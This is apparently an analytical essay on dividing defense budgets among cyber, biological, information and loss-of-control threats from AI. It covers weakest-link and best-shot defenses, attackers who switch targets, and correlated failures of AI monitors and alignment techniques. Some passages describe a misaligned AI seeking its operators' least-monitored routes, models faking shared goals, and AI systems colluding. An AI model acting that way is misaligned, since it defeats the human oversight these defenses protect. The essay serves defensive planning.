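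The allocation would change if the threats did unequal harm. If a cyber catastrophe did half as much damage as each of the others, its 2 percent risk would count as 1 percent. The first $500 million would lower the risks of loss of control and biological attack to 1 percent, and the remaining $100 million would be divided equally among all four threats. Cyber defense would receive $25 million instead of $100 million, and information defense $25 million instead of nothing.

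The warning against averting everything applies to measures that take a noticeable share of a society's total consumption. A long international slowdown of AI could be one such measure if it delayed a large increase in productivity, and rebuilding the computer systems behind a country's power, water and banking could be another. A government weighing several measures of that size should compare whole packages, because the case for each measure depends on which others it adopts.

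### Policies that reduce two risks at once

Some spending reduces more than one threat. If one policy would prevent both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, Martin and Pindyck treat the two as a single type of catastrophe. Its frequency is the sum of the two frequencies, and its damage is a mixture of the two kinds of damage. The combined benefit is B₁ + B₂, and society pays the cost once.

The same method works for policies that only make catastrophes rarer. In welfare units, halving a catastrophe's frequency gives half the benefit of eliminating it, so a policy that cuts the frequency of one catastrophe by a proportion p₁ and of another by p₂ has a benefit of p₁B₁ + p₂B₂. Willingness to pay is only roughly proportional to the reduction. With η at 2, eliminating the pandemic risk in the seven-catastrophe application is worth 15.9 percent of consumption, and halving it is worth about 8.6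 percent, slightly more than half as much.

Sharing costs can make a program worth funding when it otherwise wouldn't be. With η at 4, preventing bioterrorism costs 3 percent of consumption and isn't in the best set. But Martin and Pindyck expect defenses against nuclear and biological terrorism to rely partly on the same surveillance and intelligence. If a government is already paying for these to stop nuclear attacks, the extra cost of stopping biological ones may be lower. On their figures, adding bioterrorism prevention becomes worthwhile once the extra cost is below about 1.9 percent of consumption.

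When catastrophes are final, dependence between threats makes a policy that works against all of them more attractive relative to a policy against one. Suppose a funder facing the two 10 percent risks can either halve both or eliminate one for the same price. If the threats are independent, halving both lowers total risk by 9.25 points and eliminating one lowers it by 9. In the two-state model, the figures are 7.8 and 7.1 points. If the threats always strike together, and still do so after the policy takes effect, halving both lowers total risk by 5 points and eliminating one achieves nothing. Adding up a program's separate effects on each threat misses this relative advantage. A funder who believes that AI progress drives several threats should therefore be willing to pay somewhat more for a program against all of them, relative to a program against one, than those sums suggest. Testing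 new models for every kind of dangerous ability is an example of a program that works against all of them.

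## Identifying whether protection depends on the weakest, the best or the total effort

The calculations so far have assumed that protection against each threat depends on total spending, but many defenses depend on the weakest or the best effort instead. If nine DNA companies screen their orders and a tenth doesn't, an attacker can order from the tenth, so better screening at the other nine achieves little. But if one laboratory develops a good vaccine, everyone can use it, and other laboratories' failures hardly matter.

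The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three ways in which separate efforts combine into shared protection. If xᵢ is the effort of participant i and X is the protection that everyone receives, they are:

- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

Suppose a government can divide $60 million among three companies, and each million buys one unit of effort.

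| Split ($ million) | Weakest link | Best shot | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 / 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 30 / 20 / 10 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| 60 / 0 / 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

When the companies' costs are equal, an even split is best for a weakest link, giving all the money to one company is best for a best shot, and the split makes no difference for a sum. If the third company could produce a unit for $500,000, it should get all the money under a sum, and the total would rise to 120 units. Under a weakest link, it should get only $12 million and the other two $24 million each, so that each company produces 24 units.

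Real defenses often fall between a sum and a weakest link. In a published correction, Hirshleifer (1985) gives a formula for these cases that ranks the efforts from smallest to largest, multiplies each by a weight, and adds them up. With three companies and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, a small increase in effort at the weakest company would be four times as valuable as the same increase at the strongest.

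### Who pays when protection is shared

When several organizations benefit from the same protection, each may leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, written with computer security in mind, shows how free riding depends on the way efforts combine.

In a hypothetical case, two companies rely on one system that has a 50 percent chance of failing. Failure would cost the first company $40 million and the second $10 million, and every $1 million spent protecting the system halves the chance of failure. Each company spends until another dollar would save it less than a dollar of expected loss.

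| How efforts combine | Chance of failure if each company decides alone | Chance of failure if they decide together |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Weakest link | 14.4% | 5.8% |

When protection depends on total effort, the first company makes all the effort and the second free rides. When it depends on the weakest link, the second company stops at 14.4 percent, and the first gains nothing by going further alone. In Varian's terms, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost determines reliability in the total-effort case, and the participant with the lowest ratio determines it in the weakest-link case.

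What a grant can achieve depends on which case applies. If protection depends on total effort and a foundation contributed $2 million, the first company would spend $2 million less and the system would be no safer. In the weakest-link case, if the foundation paid for $2 million of extra effort at the second company, the first company would match it, and the chance of failure would drop from 14.4 to 3.6 percent.

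The number of participants also matters. If ten companies each stood to lose $40 million and protection depended on their total effort, they would still stop at 3.6 percent, although the best level for the group would be about 0.4 percent. If protection depended on the weakest effort, ten identical companies would stop at the best level for the group. But companies usually differ, and Varian finds that weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to include a company that finds the effort expensive.

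Best shots are also prone to free riding. In Varian's model, they do as badly as sums, where a single participant makes all the effort. Hirshleifer found that best shots do worse than sums and weakest links do better. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly support this ranking.

### Sorting AI defenses

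Gene-synthesis screening is close to a weakest link, because an attacker needs only one company that will fill the order. In early 2026, according to the newsletter The Counterfactual, no country legally required these companies to screen, and voluntary screening was inconsistent. A bill in the US Senate would make screening mandatory. The Center for Health Security's *CHS commends senators' new bill to create federal biotech security framework* (2026) supports the bill and notes that many leading US firms already meet its standards. Most of the gain would therefore come from the remaining firms. Varian's analysis also favors this kind of rule. Under a weakest link, making companies pay for any failure they cause does not generally produce the right effort, but making them liable for falling below a minimum standard of care can.

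Legally required screening can still miss dangerous orders. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* points out that most systems compare orders with known pathogens and toxins. AI may be able to redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles them, or divide it into pieces that look harmless separately. The US bill also covers only providers that sell to US customers, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. A provider that sells only elsewhere could remain the weakest link.

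If a program uses 50 shared software components and each has an independent 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets an intruder in, the program has a 39 percent chance of containing at least one such flaw. Spending heavily on only the ten best-known components would leave most of that risk in place.

Developing a vaccine is a best-shot problem, because one team's discovery could serve everyone. So is finding a decisive safety technique, such as a reliable way to stop AI systems from acting against their operators. Getting every developer to use the technique might still be a weakest-link problem, if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe.

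When patching protects many separate organizations, protection depends more on total effort, because each patched hospital is one fewer that an attacker can shut down. Within a single network, protection can depend on the weakest machine, if one unpatched machine gives access to the rest. Disease surveillance also depends roughly on total effort, since each new site covers more people, though a surveillance network may need a minimum size to be useful.

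Every threat has defenses of all three kinds.

| Threat | Weakest link | Best shot | Closer to a sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Security of a program's components | A tool that finds flaws automatically | Patching across organizations |
| Biological | Screening of DNA orders | A vaccine | Disease surveillance |
| Information | Provenance marking by AI tools | A reliable detector of fakes | Local reporting and fact-checking |
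| Loss of control | Adoption of safety standards by developers | A decisive safety technique | Human review of AI systems' actions |

A planner should therefore classify each defense separately, because "biological defense" is too broad a category for deciding whether to spread or concentrate money.

### The COVID-19 vaccine portfolio

The rule of concentrating on a best shot assumes the funder knows which attempt will be best. In 2020 nobody knew which COVID-19 vaccine would work. Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine program, backed six main candidates that used three general technologies, or platforms. Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech used RNA, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson used viral vectors, and Novavax and Sanofi-GSK used protein subunits.

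Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, a group that included the economist Michael Kremer, modeled how many candidates a country should support. The country pays for factories before trials finish and loses the money if the vaccine fails, but gets doses three months sooner if it succeeds. Success requires four things, with these chances as of August 2020:

1. A vaccine against the virus is possible at all (90 percent).
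2. The platform works (80 percent for established platforms such as viral vectors and protein subunits, 60 percent for RNA and 40 percent for DNA).
3. The particular version of the platform works (80 percent).
4. The candidate itself works and its maker can produce it at scale (50 percent in the last phase of trials, falling to 14 percent before human trials).

A viral-vector candidate in the last phase thus had a 28.8 percent chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). Candidates that share a platform or version can fail together, so a second candidate adds more if it uses a different technology. The chances below for candidates in the last phase follow from the same figures.

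| Candidates funded | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| One viral vector | 28.8% |
| Two viral vectors, same version | 43.2% |
| Two viral vectors, different versions | 46.1% |
| One viral vector and one protein subunit | 48.4% |
| Ten viral vectors, same version | 57.5% |
| Five viral vectors of one version and five protein subunits of one version | 77.0% |

Diversifying across platforms adds about 5 percentage points to the chance that at least one vaccine succeeds when there are two candidates, and almost 20 when there are ten. The gain grows because candidates that share one version of the viral-vector platform cannot raise the chance above 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 57.6 percent, however many there are. Diversification can also justify adding a weaker candidate. An RNA vaccine in the last phase had only a 21.6 percent chance of success, but adding it to one viral vector was about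 as good as adding a second viral vector of the same version.

The best portfolio for the United States contained 27 vaccine candidates. It included factories for 462 million courses of vaccine a month, more than the country's population, because only about 98 million of those were likely to be usable. It cost $170 per person and had an expected benefit of $923. Chile, with a smaller economy to protect, should have funded 12 candidates.

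These numbers are high partly because vaccine development isn't a pure best-shot problem. Doses from different successful vaccines add up, so a second success speeds up vaccination. Still, the first candidates matter most. With half the budget, the United States would have funded 18 candidates and kept 84 percent of the benefit.

Ahuja and colleagues also tested what happens if candidates of the same version are more likely to fail together. They doubled the chance that a version fails and halved the chance that an individual candidate fails, intending to keep the overall chance of success constant. The best US portfolio grew from 27 to 30 candidates, which fits the idea that stronger dependence calls for more diversification. But as described, their adjustment raises the chance of success for a viral vector in the middle phase of trials from 18 to 29 percent, so some of the growth may have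 come from better odds.

Several vaccines worked, including the RNA ones. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been luck, or that they may have underestimated the odds of success or the correlation between the vaccines' outcomes. Diversification turned out not to be critical, but more capacity would have been valuable. They estimate that the recommended investment would have let the United States finish vaccinating by March 2021 instead of that summer, a gain worth $167 billion.

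A funder looking for a decisive safety technique has no comparable record of success rates but faces the same kind of ceiling. Its projects could all fail together if they depend on reading an AI model's written reasoning and that reasoning doesn't reflect what the model is doing. A project based on a different assumption may deserve money even if it looks less promising on its own.

### When the attacker chooses the target

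A human attacker, unlike a virus, may look for the least protected country. Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a defender who divides a budget among several sites before an attacker chooses one. The defender does best by making the attacker's most attractive option as unattractive as possible, which usually means equalizing the attacker's expected gain across the protected sites.

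*Strategic Adjustment Activity* (2019), a classroom exercise, gives a defender 100 units of protection to divide among four targets. Each unit lowers the chance of a successful attack on its target by one percentage point. The defender loses 2.5 points whichever target falls, but the attacker values the targets differently. Protection should go first to target 4 until it is no more attractive to the attacker than target 3, then to both until they are no more attractive than target 2, and then to all three.

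| Target | Attacker's gain from success | Units of protection | Chance of success | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.7 | 92.3% | 7.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 38.5 | 61.5% | 7.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 53.8 | 46.2% | 7.4 |

The attacker is now indifferent between targets 2, 3 and 4. In Powell's solution, the attacker then chooses the one whose attack harms the defender least, which is target 4. The defender can bring this about by protecting target 4 very slightly less. The expected loss is about 1.15 points, compared with 1.88 if the defender protects all four targets equally. If all the protection goes to target 4, the expected loss is 2.5, because the attacker would then take target 3 with certainty.

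Extra protection can do harm. If the defender had 30 more units that worked only at target 4, the attacker would move to target 2 or 3, and the expected loss would rise to at least 1.54 points. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes a target like target 4 as "too secure".

Defenders rarely know exactly what attackers want. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) analyzed a defender who has only a probability distribution over the attacker's preferences. This uncertainty gives the defender a reason to hedge, but leaving a target unprotected can still be best. They also found that a defender generally does better by announcing its defenses, because this steers attackers toward less damaging targets. But Bier notes that secrecy helps when a defense can't cover every target, as with air marshals on flights, and that decoys can work when attackers don't know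 where the valuable data is.

### Evidence that attackers switch

The best-known evidence comes from airport security. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analyzed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations increased. Stronger embassy defenses reduced attacks in which terrorists seized a building and took hostages, but assassinations increased.

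CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department database, summarizes a review of five studies of airport security. On average, hijackings fell by about 6 per period and other attacks rose by about 7. The effect on all attacks combined was not statistically significant.

Metal detectors may still have been useful, because the studies counted incidents and a kidnapping may do less harm than a hijacked plane. Four of the five studies also used data from the same two decades, so they provide less independent evidence than five studies of different periods would. But they show that counting only hijackings would have greatly overstated the benefit, and counting blocked DNA orders or blocked accounts on an AI service could be misleading in the same way.

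Stronger defenses can also change how hard attackers try. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, Zhuang and Bier (2007) show that an attacker may reduce their effort because an attack is less worthwhile, or increase it to make up for the lower chance of success.

If a bank's better security only sends intruders to another bank, each bank has a reason to spend more than is good for the group, which is the reverse of free riding. Bier shows that separate defenders then spend more in total than a single defender would, and end up worse off after costs. But a bank that fixes a flaw in software all banks use also protects the others, so it is likely to spend too little on the fix. A government should therefore subsidize the shared fix before each bank's own defenses.

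### Protecting every target at once

Some defenses protect all targets. For example, intelligence work can stop an attack before the attacker picks a target. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) includes border defense and counterterrorist operations in this group.

Whether to protect targets individually or through a shared program depends largely on how many there are. Suppose a country has 20 water utilities that are equally attractive to attackers, and spending $5 million on one halves the chance that an attack on it succeeds. Protecting just one achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can choose another. Protecting all 20 individually costs $100 million, so a shared program that halves the chance of success at every utility is better if it costs less than that. With four utilities, the program would have to cost less than $20 million.

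Bier finds that as the number of similar targets grows, protecting each one individually eventually stops being worth the cost, unless attackers care about only a few of them. The defender then does better to make attacks require more resources or bring less reward, for example through intelligence work that makes a plot more likely to fail. For AI threats, measures that protect many targets at once could include removing a flaw from a widely used component or preventing a model from helping with attacks.

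### Which AI threats can switch

Cyberattacks, deliberate biological attacks and influence campaigns have human attackers who can change targets or methods, while accidental laboratory releases and natural outbreaks have no attacker. A vaccine or a hospital ward works against both deliberate and accidental outbreaks, so its value depends less on guessing what an attacker will do.

Loss of control can resemble either an accident or an attack. A malfunctioning system does not seek out gaps in the defenses, so the planner can treat its risk like that of an industrial accident. But a capable system that pursued a goal against its operators' wishes might look for whatever they had failed to monitor. In that case, the planner should check the least monitored route first, as they would against a human attacker.

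When attackers switch targets or methods, they probably stay within the same threat most of the time. Walter Enders found that hijackers moved to other logistically complex attacks such as kidnapping, according to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*. A gang that extorts money from hospitals is more likely to try a different hospital than to build a pathogen. States are the main exception, since one government may have both hackers and propagandists and can shift work between them. So a planner can usually set the budget for each of the four threats by how much risk the next dollar removes, after allowing for attackers who adapt. Within each threat, the planner can usually divide the money so that attackers expect the same gain from every target.

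## Finding failures that would disable several defenses at once

A budget can give every threat the right amount of money and still leave several defenses exposed to a single failure. This matters most for layered defenses, because a threat succeeds only when every layer against it fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme case. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10 percent of the time all fail together once in ten billion trials if their failures are independent. If they always fail in the same conditions, all ten fail once in ten trials, and a single technique that failed 1 percent of the time would be safer than all ten combined.

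Clustering among threats, by contrast, lowers the chance that at least one strikes, as long as each threat's own probability stays the same. The earlier example of two threats, each with a 10 percent probability, showed this.

Multiplying the failure rates of several layers is valid only if the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify this assumption when software has to be extremely reliable. No experiment could confirm a combined failure rate like one in ten billion, and a figure calculated this way is best treated as optimistic.

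### The beta-factor method

Nuclear engineers have a simple way to allow for shared failures. Let Q be the chance that a layer fails, and β (beta) the fraction of those failures that come from a cause it shares with the other layers. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a reliability-software manual, states the main assumption that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

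The common cause then has a chance of βQ, and each layer fails for reasons of its own with a chance of (1 − β)Q. Two layers both fail with a chance of about

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)².

If two layers each fail 1 percent of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, both fail together about 0.108 percent of the time. Shared failures account for 0.1 percent, and separate failures that happen to coincide account for the other 0.008 percent. Fully independent layers would both fail only 0.01 percent of the time, so the shared failures make joint failure about eleven times as likely.

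| Layers, each failing 1% of the time | No shared failures | 1% shared | 10% shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.108% | 1% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.100% | 1% |

When defense layers share a tenth of their failures, adding a third layer lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.108 to 0.100 percent. Halving the fraction of failures shared by the first two would lower it to 0.059 percent. Once there are two layers, money usually does more good if it makes the existing layers less alike than if it adds another.

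The method assumes that a common cause disables every layer, although a real one might disable only two out of four. Nuclear risk analysts mostly use more detailed models that allow for this, and they have decades of plant records from which to estimate how often components fail together. AI defenses have no such records, so a planner should try several values of β and see whether the decision changes.

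### Three accidents

In January 1961, a US B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. According to *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien et al., 2023), one of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the aircraft's breakup made two more ineffective, which left a single switch to prevent a detonation.

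At Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed disabled nearly all the backup generators. Three reactors lost cooling and melted down. A map of the generators' heights above sea level would have shown that one flood could disable nearly all of them, which a count of the generators could not show.

In the third case, a defense caused the failure. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that organizations had bought to protect themselves. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries.

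### Programs written separately

Defenses can also fail together when they share no equipment. Engineers had proposed running several versions of a critical program side by side and acting on the majority answer, which helps only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this condition. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases.

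Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with the roughly 127 times we would expect from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and these shared faults occurred at both universities. For example, some students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson thought the instructions were clear. One explanation they offer is that some parts of any problem are harder than others, so people working alone still make mistakes in the same places. In later work with a formal model, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how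 programmers work would do little to reduce such faults.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry tests. Of those 48, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million cases, 3.7 times the 115 expected if they failed independently.

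That looks better than the students' ratio of about ten, but the ratio depends heavily on which programs are in the pool. When the pool was limited to one language, it ranged from 17 to 155. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different agents didn't eliminate shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs had failures, 55 percent of those from different agents failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 percent of those from the same agent.

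Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But one bad program, which two better programs can easily outvote, accounted for more than half of all the individual failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures each, so voting did much less against the mistakes that many programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of that gain. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming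 language or the wording of the request. A planner who pays for a second AI-written system should therefore insist on a different model, and should still expect less than half of the benefit that independent failures would give.

### Errors that AI models share

Many proposed defenses use one AI model to check the work of another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that checkers that make different mistakes may become harder to find as AI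 improves.

Adding more models helps less than it would if they failed independently. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1 percent of the items, which would almost never happen with independent errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the correct answer did not always win the vote.

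How often every model fails on the same question varies by task. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models tested failed on the same 5.2 percent of one set of mathematics problems. On a set of graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models correctly answered each of the 130 questions that all of them had attempted.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* also shows mathematically that correlations between pairs of layers do not determine how often all the layers fail together. A planner therefore has to measure that joint failure rate directly. Suppose three layers each fail half the time and every pair is independent. The chance that all three fail together can be anything from zero to 25 percent, although full independence would make it 12.5 percent.

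For two checkers, correlation and accuracy together do determine the answer. If the checkers wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ (rho), both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this formula to examine 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and it rose slightly when the verdicts were read another way. For individual pairs, that share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent. A buyer would learn more from testing a particular pair of checkers together than from knowing that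 they come from different families.

When two layers have the same low failure rate, ρ is almost equal to β, so these measurements give a rough estimate of β for the beta-factor method. If two AI monitors each miss 1 percent of dangerous actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.26, about 0.27 percent of dangerous actions will get past both, 27 times the rate for independent monitors. Judging whether a statement is true is a different task from watching for misbehavior, so the correlation between monitors could be higher or lower. Still, a β of 10 percent looks optimistic for two monitors built on similar models.

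### Shared weaknesses of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai looked for shared failures among techniques meant to keep AI systems from acting against people's interests. They chose seven:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
- the same method with ratings from another AI model
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model
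- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge
- representation engineering, which adjusts how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals
- iterated amplification, in which people break hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems and train a stronger one on the results

They then considered seven conditions under which a technique might fail.

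| Condition | Techniques prone to fail (of 7) | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Training for good behavior carries over badly to new situations | 6 | 0 |
| AI capability becomes extreme or jumps suddenly | 4 | 1 |
| Models learn early to pretend that they share human goals | 4 | 0 |
| Training on one narrow task causes broad misbehavior | 4 | 0 |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | 4 | 0 |
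| AI systems collude with each other | 3 | 1 |
| Developers refuse to pay the cost in money or performance | 2 | 1 |

The two kinds of feedback training and weak-to-strong generalization share five of these weaknesses. All three are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models, so a company could adopt them all and gain little protection from the second and third. Debate and representation engineering share only one weakness, the failure to carry good behavior over to new situations. Dung and Mai recommend more research on whether the two can work together.

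The table contains judgments, and Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory. An entry means that the chance of failure is not negligible, which could be 1 percent or 50 percent, so the table can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate. The table also conflicts with the text in places. For instance, it lists no problems with pretense or collusion for iterated amplification, but the text says the method may be prone to both. The analysis covers only loss of control, and it leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which might fail under different conditions than training methods do.

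### Searching a whole budget

A planner can extend the same kind of table to all four threats:

1. List what each defense relies on, including its AI model, cloud provider, software, data, staff, legal authority, funder and electricity. Ask suppliers what they rely on too.
2. Put the defenses against all four threats in one table and mark every item that more than one of them needs.
3. For each shared item, estimate the chance that it fails, which defenses would stop working and for how long.
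4. Multiply that chance by the extra risk while those defenses are down, and deal with the largest result first.

The table for a small, hypothetical budget might look like this.

| Relied on | Cyber: AI tool that finds flaws | Biological: DNA-order screening | Informational: detector of fakes | Loss of control: monitor of AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model A | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |
| Cloud provider B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
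| Law that obliges companies to cooperate | | ✓ | | ✓ |
| Grants from foundation C | | | ✓ | ✓ |

Cloud provider B has the most marks, but model A may be more dangerous. An outage is obvious, and a DNA company can hold its orders until the service returns. A blind spot in model A could go unnoticed for months, because the flaw finder would report flawed software as clean and the monitor would report misbehaving agents as well-behaved. The planner should record whether each defense fails visibly, and whether it blocks everything or lets everything through when it fails.

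The length of an outage also matters. An outage of one week in five years leaves defenses down for less than half a percent of the time, so an unrelated accident is unlikely to happen during it, but a deliberate attack might be connected to the outage.

The row for AI models needs the most care, because separate companies may use the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, the model they descend from, the training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Switching vendors changes only some of these, and vendors often train on much the same public data. Mathematical proofs and rule-based tools cover only some kinds of flaw, but for those they do not share a trained model's blind spots.

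Ghanem also proposes a test that compares how often a checker misses flaws in one model's work with how often it misses flaws that someone planted independently. If it misses 30 percent of the model's flaws and 10 percent of the planted ones, the ratio of 3 indicates a shared blind spot. Ghanem reports no results from this test. In the same article, Ghanem predicts that human reviewers are less independent if they see the machine's verdict before forming their own. Asking them to record a judgment first would cost little.

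Defenses can also share non-technical dependencies, such as a funder. Coefficient Giving, for example, is a major funder of both AI safety and biosecurity, so a change in its priorities could close programs against two threats in the same year. A second funder for the most important programs would protect against that, even if total funding stayed the same.

### Openly released models

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can monitor for misuse, close accounts, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it loses these powers over the copies people download, and its protections against cyberattack, biological attack and manipulation all lapse at once. Theft of the weights would have much the same effect.

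Under the beta-factor method, nearly all such failures are shared, so a planner should count the developer's protections as one layer. The UK AI Security Institute found that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months, so similar abilities will probably be available without those protections about half a year after a closed model's release. DNA-order screening, software patches and hospital capacity will still work then, which is a reason to fund some defenses that don't depend on any AI developer.

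Open release also removes some shared failures. A hospital or water utility that runs its own copy of a defensive model doesn't lose it when a cloud provider has an outage or a company withdraws the service.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Layers that act at different times have fewer opportunities to share a flaw. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover if it does. The probability of extinction from a given risk is

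p = c × g × e,

where c is the chance that the risk gets past prevention, g is the chance that it then gets past response, and e is the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Halving the chance that any one of the three layers fails halves the overall risk, p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise a planner to find the layer whose chance of failure the budget can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, response may be nearly hopeless, so the money should go to deflecting it and to securing food supplies. When all three layers have a reasonable chance of working, each becomes harder to improve as spending on it grows, so a large enough budget should fund all three. A small budget may run out before a second layer becomes worth funding.

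Shared failures affect this choice too. Suppose each layer fails half the time, every $100 million spent on a layer halves its chance of failure, and the planner has $300 million. Suppose also that each flaw in the table has a 5 percent chance of cancelling the effect of the spending.

| Split | No flaws | A separate flaw for each layer | One flaw that affects every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on prevention | 1.6% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
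| $100 million on each layer | 1.6% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

If no layer has a flaw, it makes no difference how the budget is split among them, because halving the risk costs the same at every layer. Spreading the money helps when each layer has its own flaw, but not when one flaw affects them all.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not model interactions between layers, but their formula can account for them if the planner estimates g and e for conditions after the earlier layers have failed. Suppose each layer fails 10 percent of the time in normal conditions, so p is 0.1 percent. If a catastrophe that gets past prevention has usually also damaged hospitals and communications, g might be 40 percent and e 20 percent, which would raise p to 0.8 percent. An emergency drill held in normal conditions could miss this increase.

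One disaster can also disable the defenses against another. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. An attack at another airport had forced flights to divert to this one, which became too congested to keep taxiing planes off the runway. Conditions such as poor international cooperation can weaken many defenses more gradually. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether it is better to spend on improving these conditions or on reducing particular risks.

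### Shared failure in the $600 million example

The best split of the $600 million leaves a total risk of 3.9 percent, compared with 14.3 percent with no defenses. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of an event that would disable every defense, such as the failure of a model they all rely on. The total risk is then 0.95 × 3.9 + 0.05 × 14.3, or 4.5 percent. The possibility of this event doesn't change the best way to divide the money among the four threats, because if it happened, the risk would be 14.3 percent under any division.

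The government could divert $100 million to remove this failure completely. If it then divides the remaining $500 million in the best way, the total risk is 4.7 percent, however likely the failure was.

| Chance of the shared failure | Total risk with $600 million on defenses | Total risk with $100 million diverted |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| 20% | 6.0% | 4.7% |

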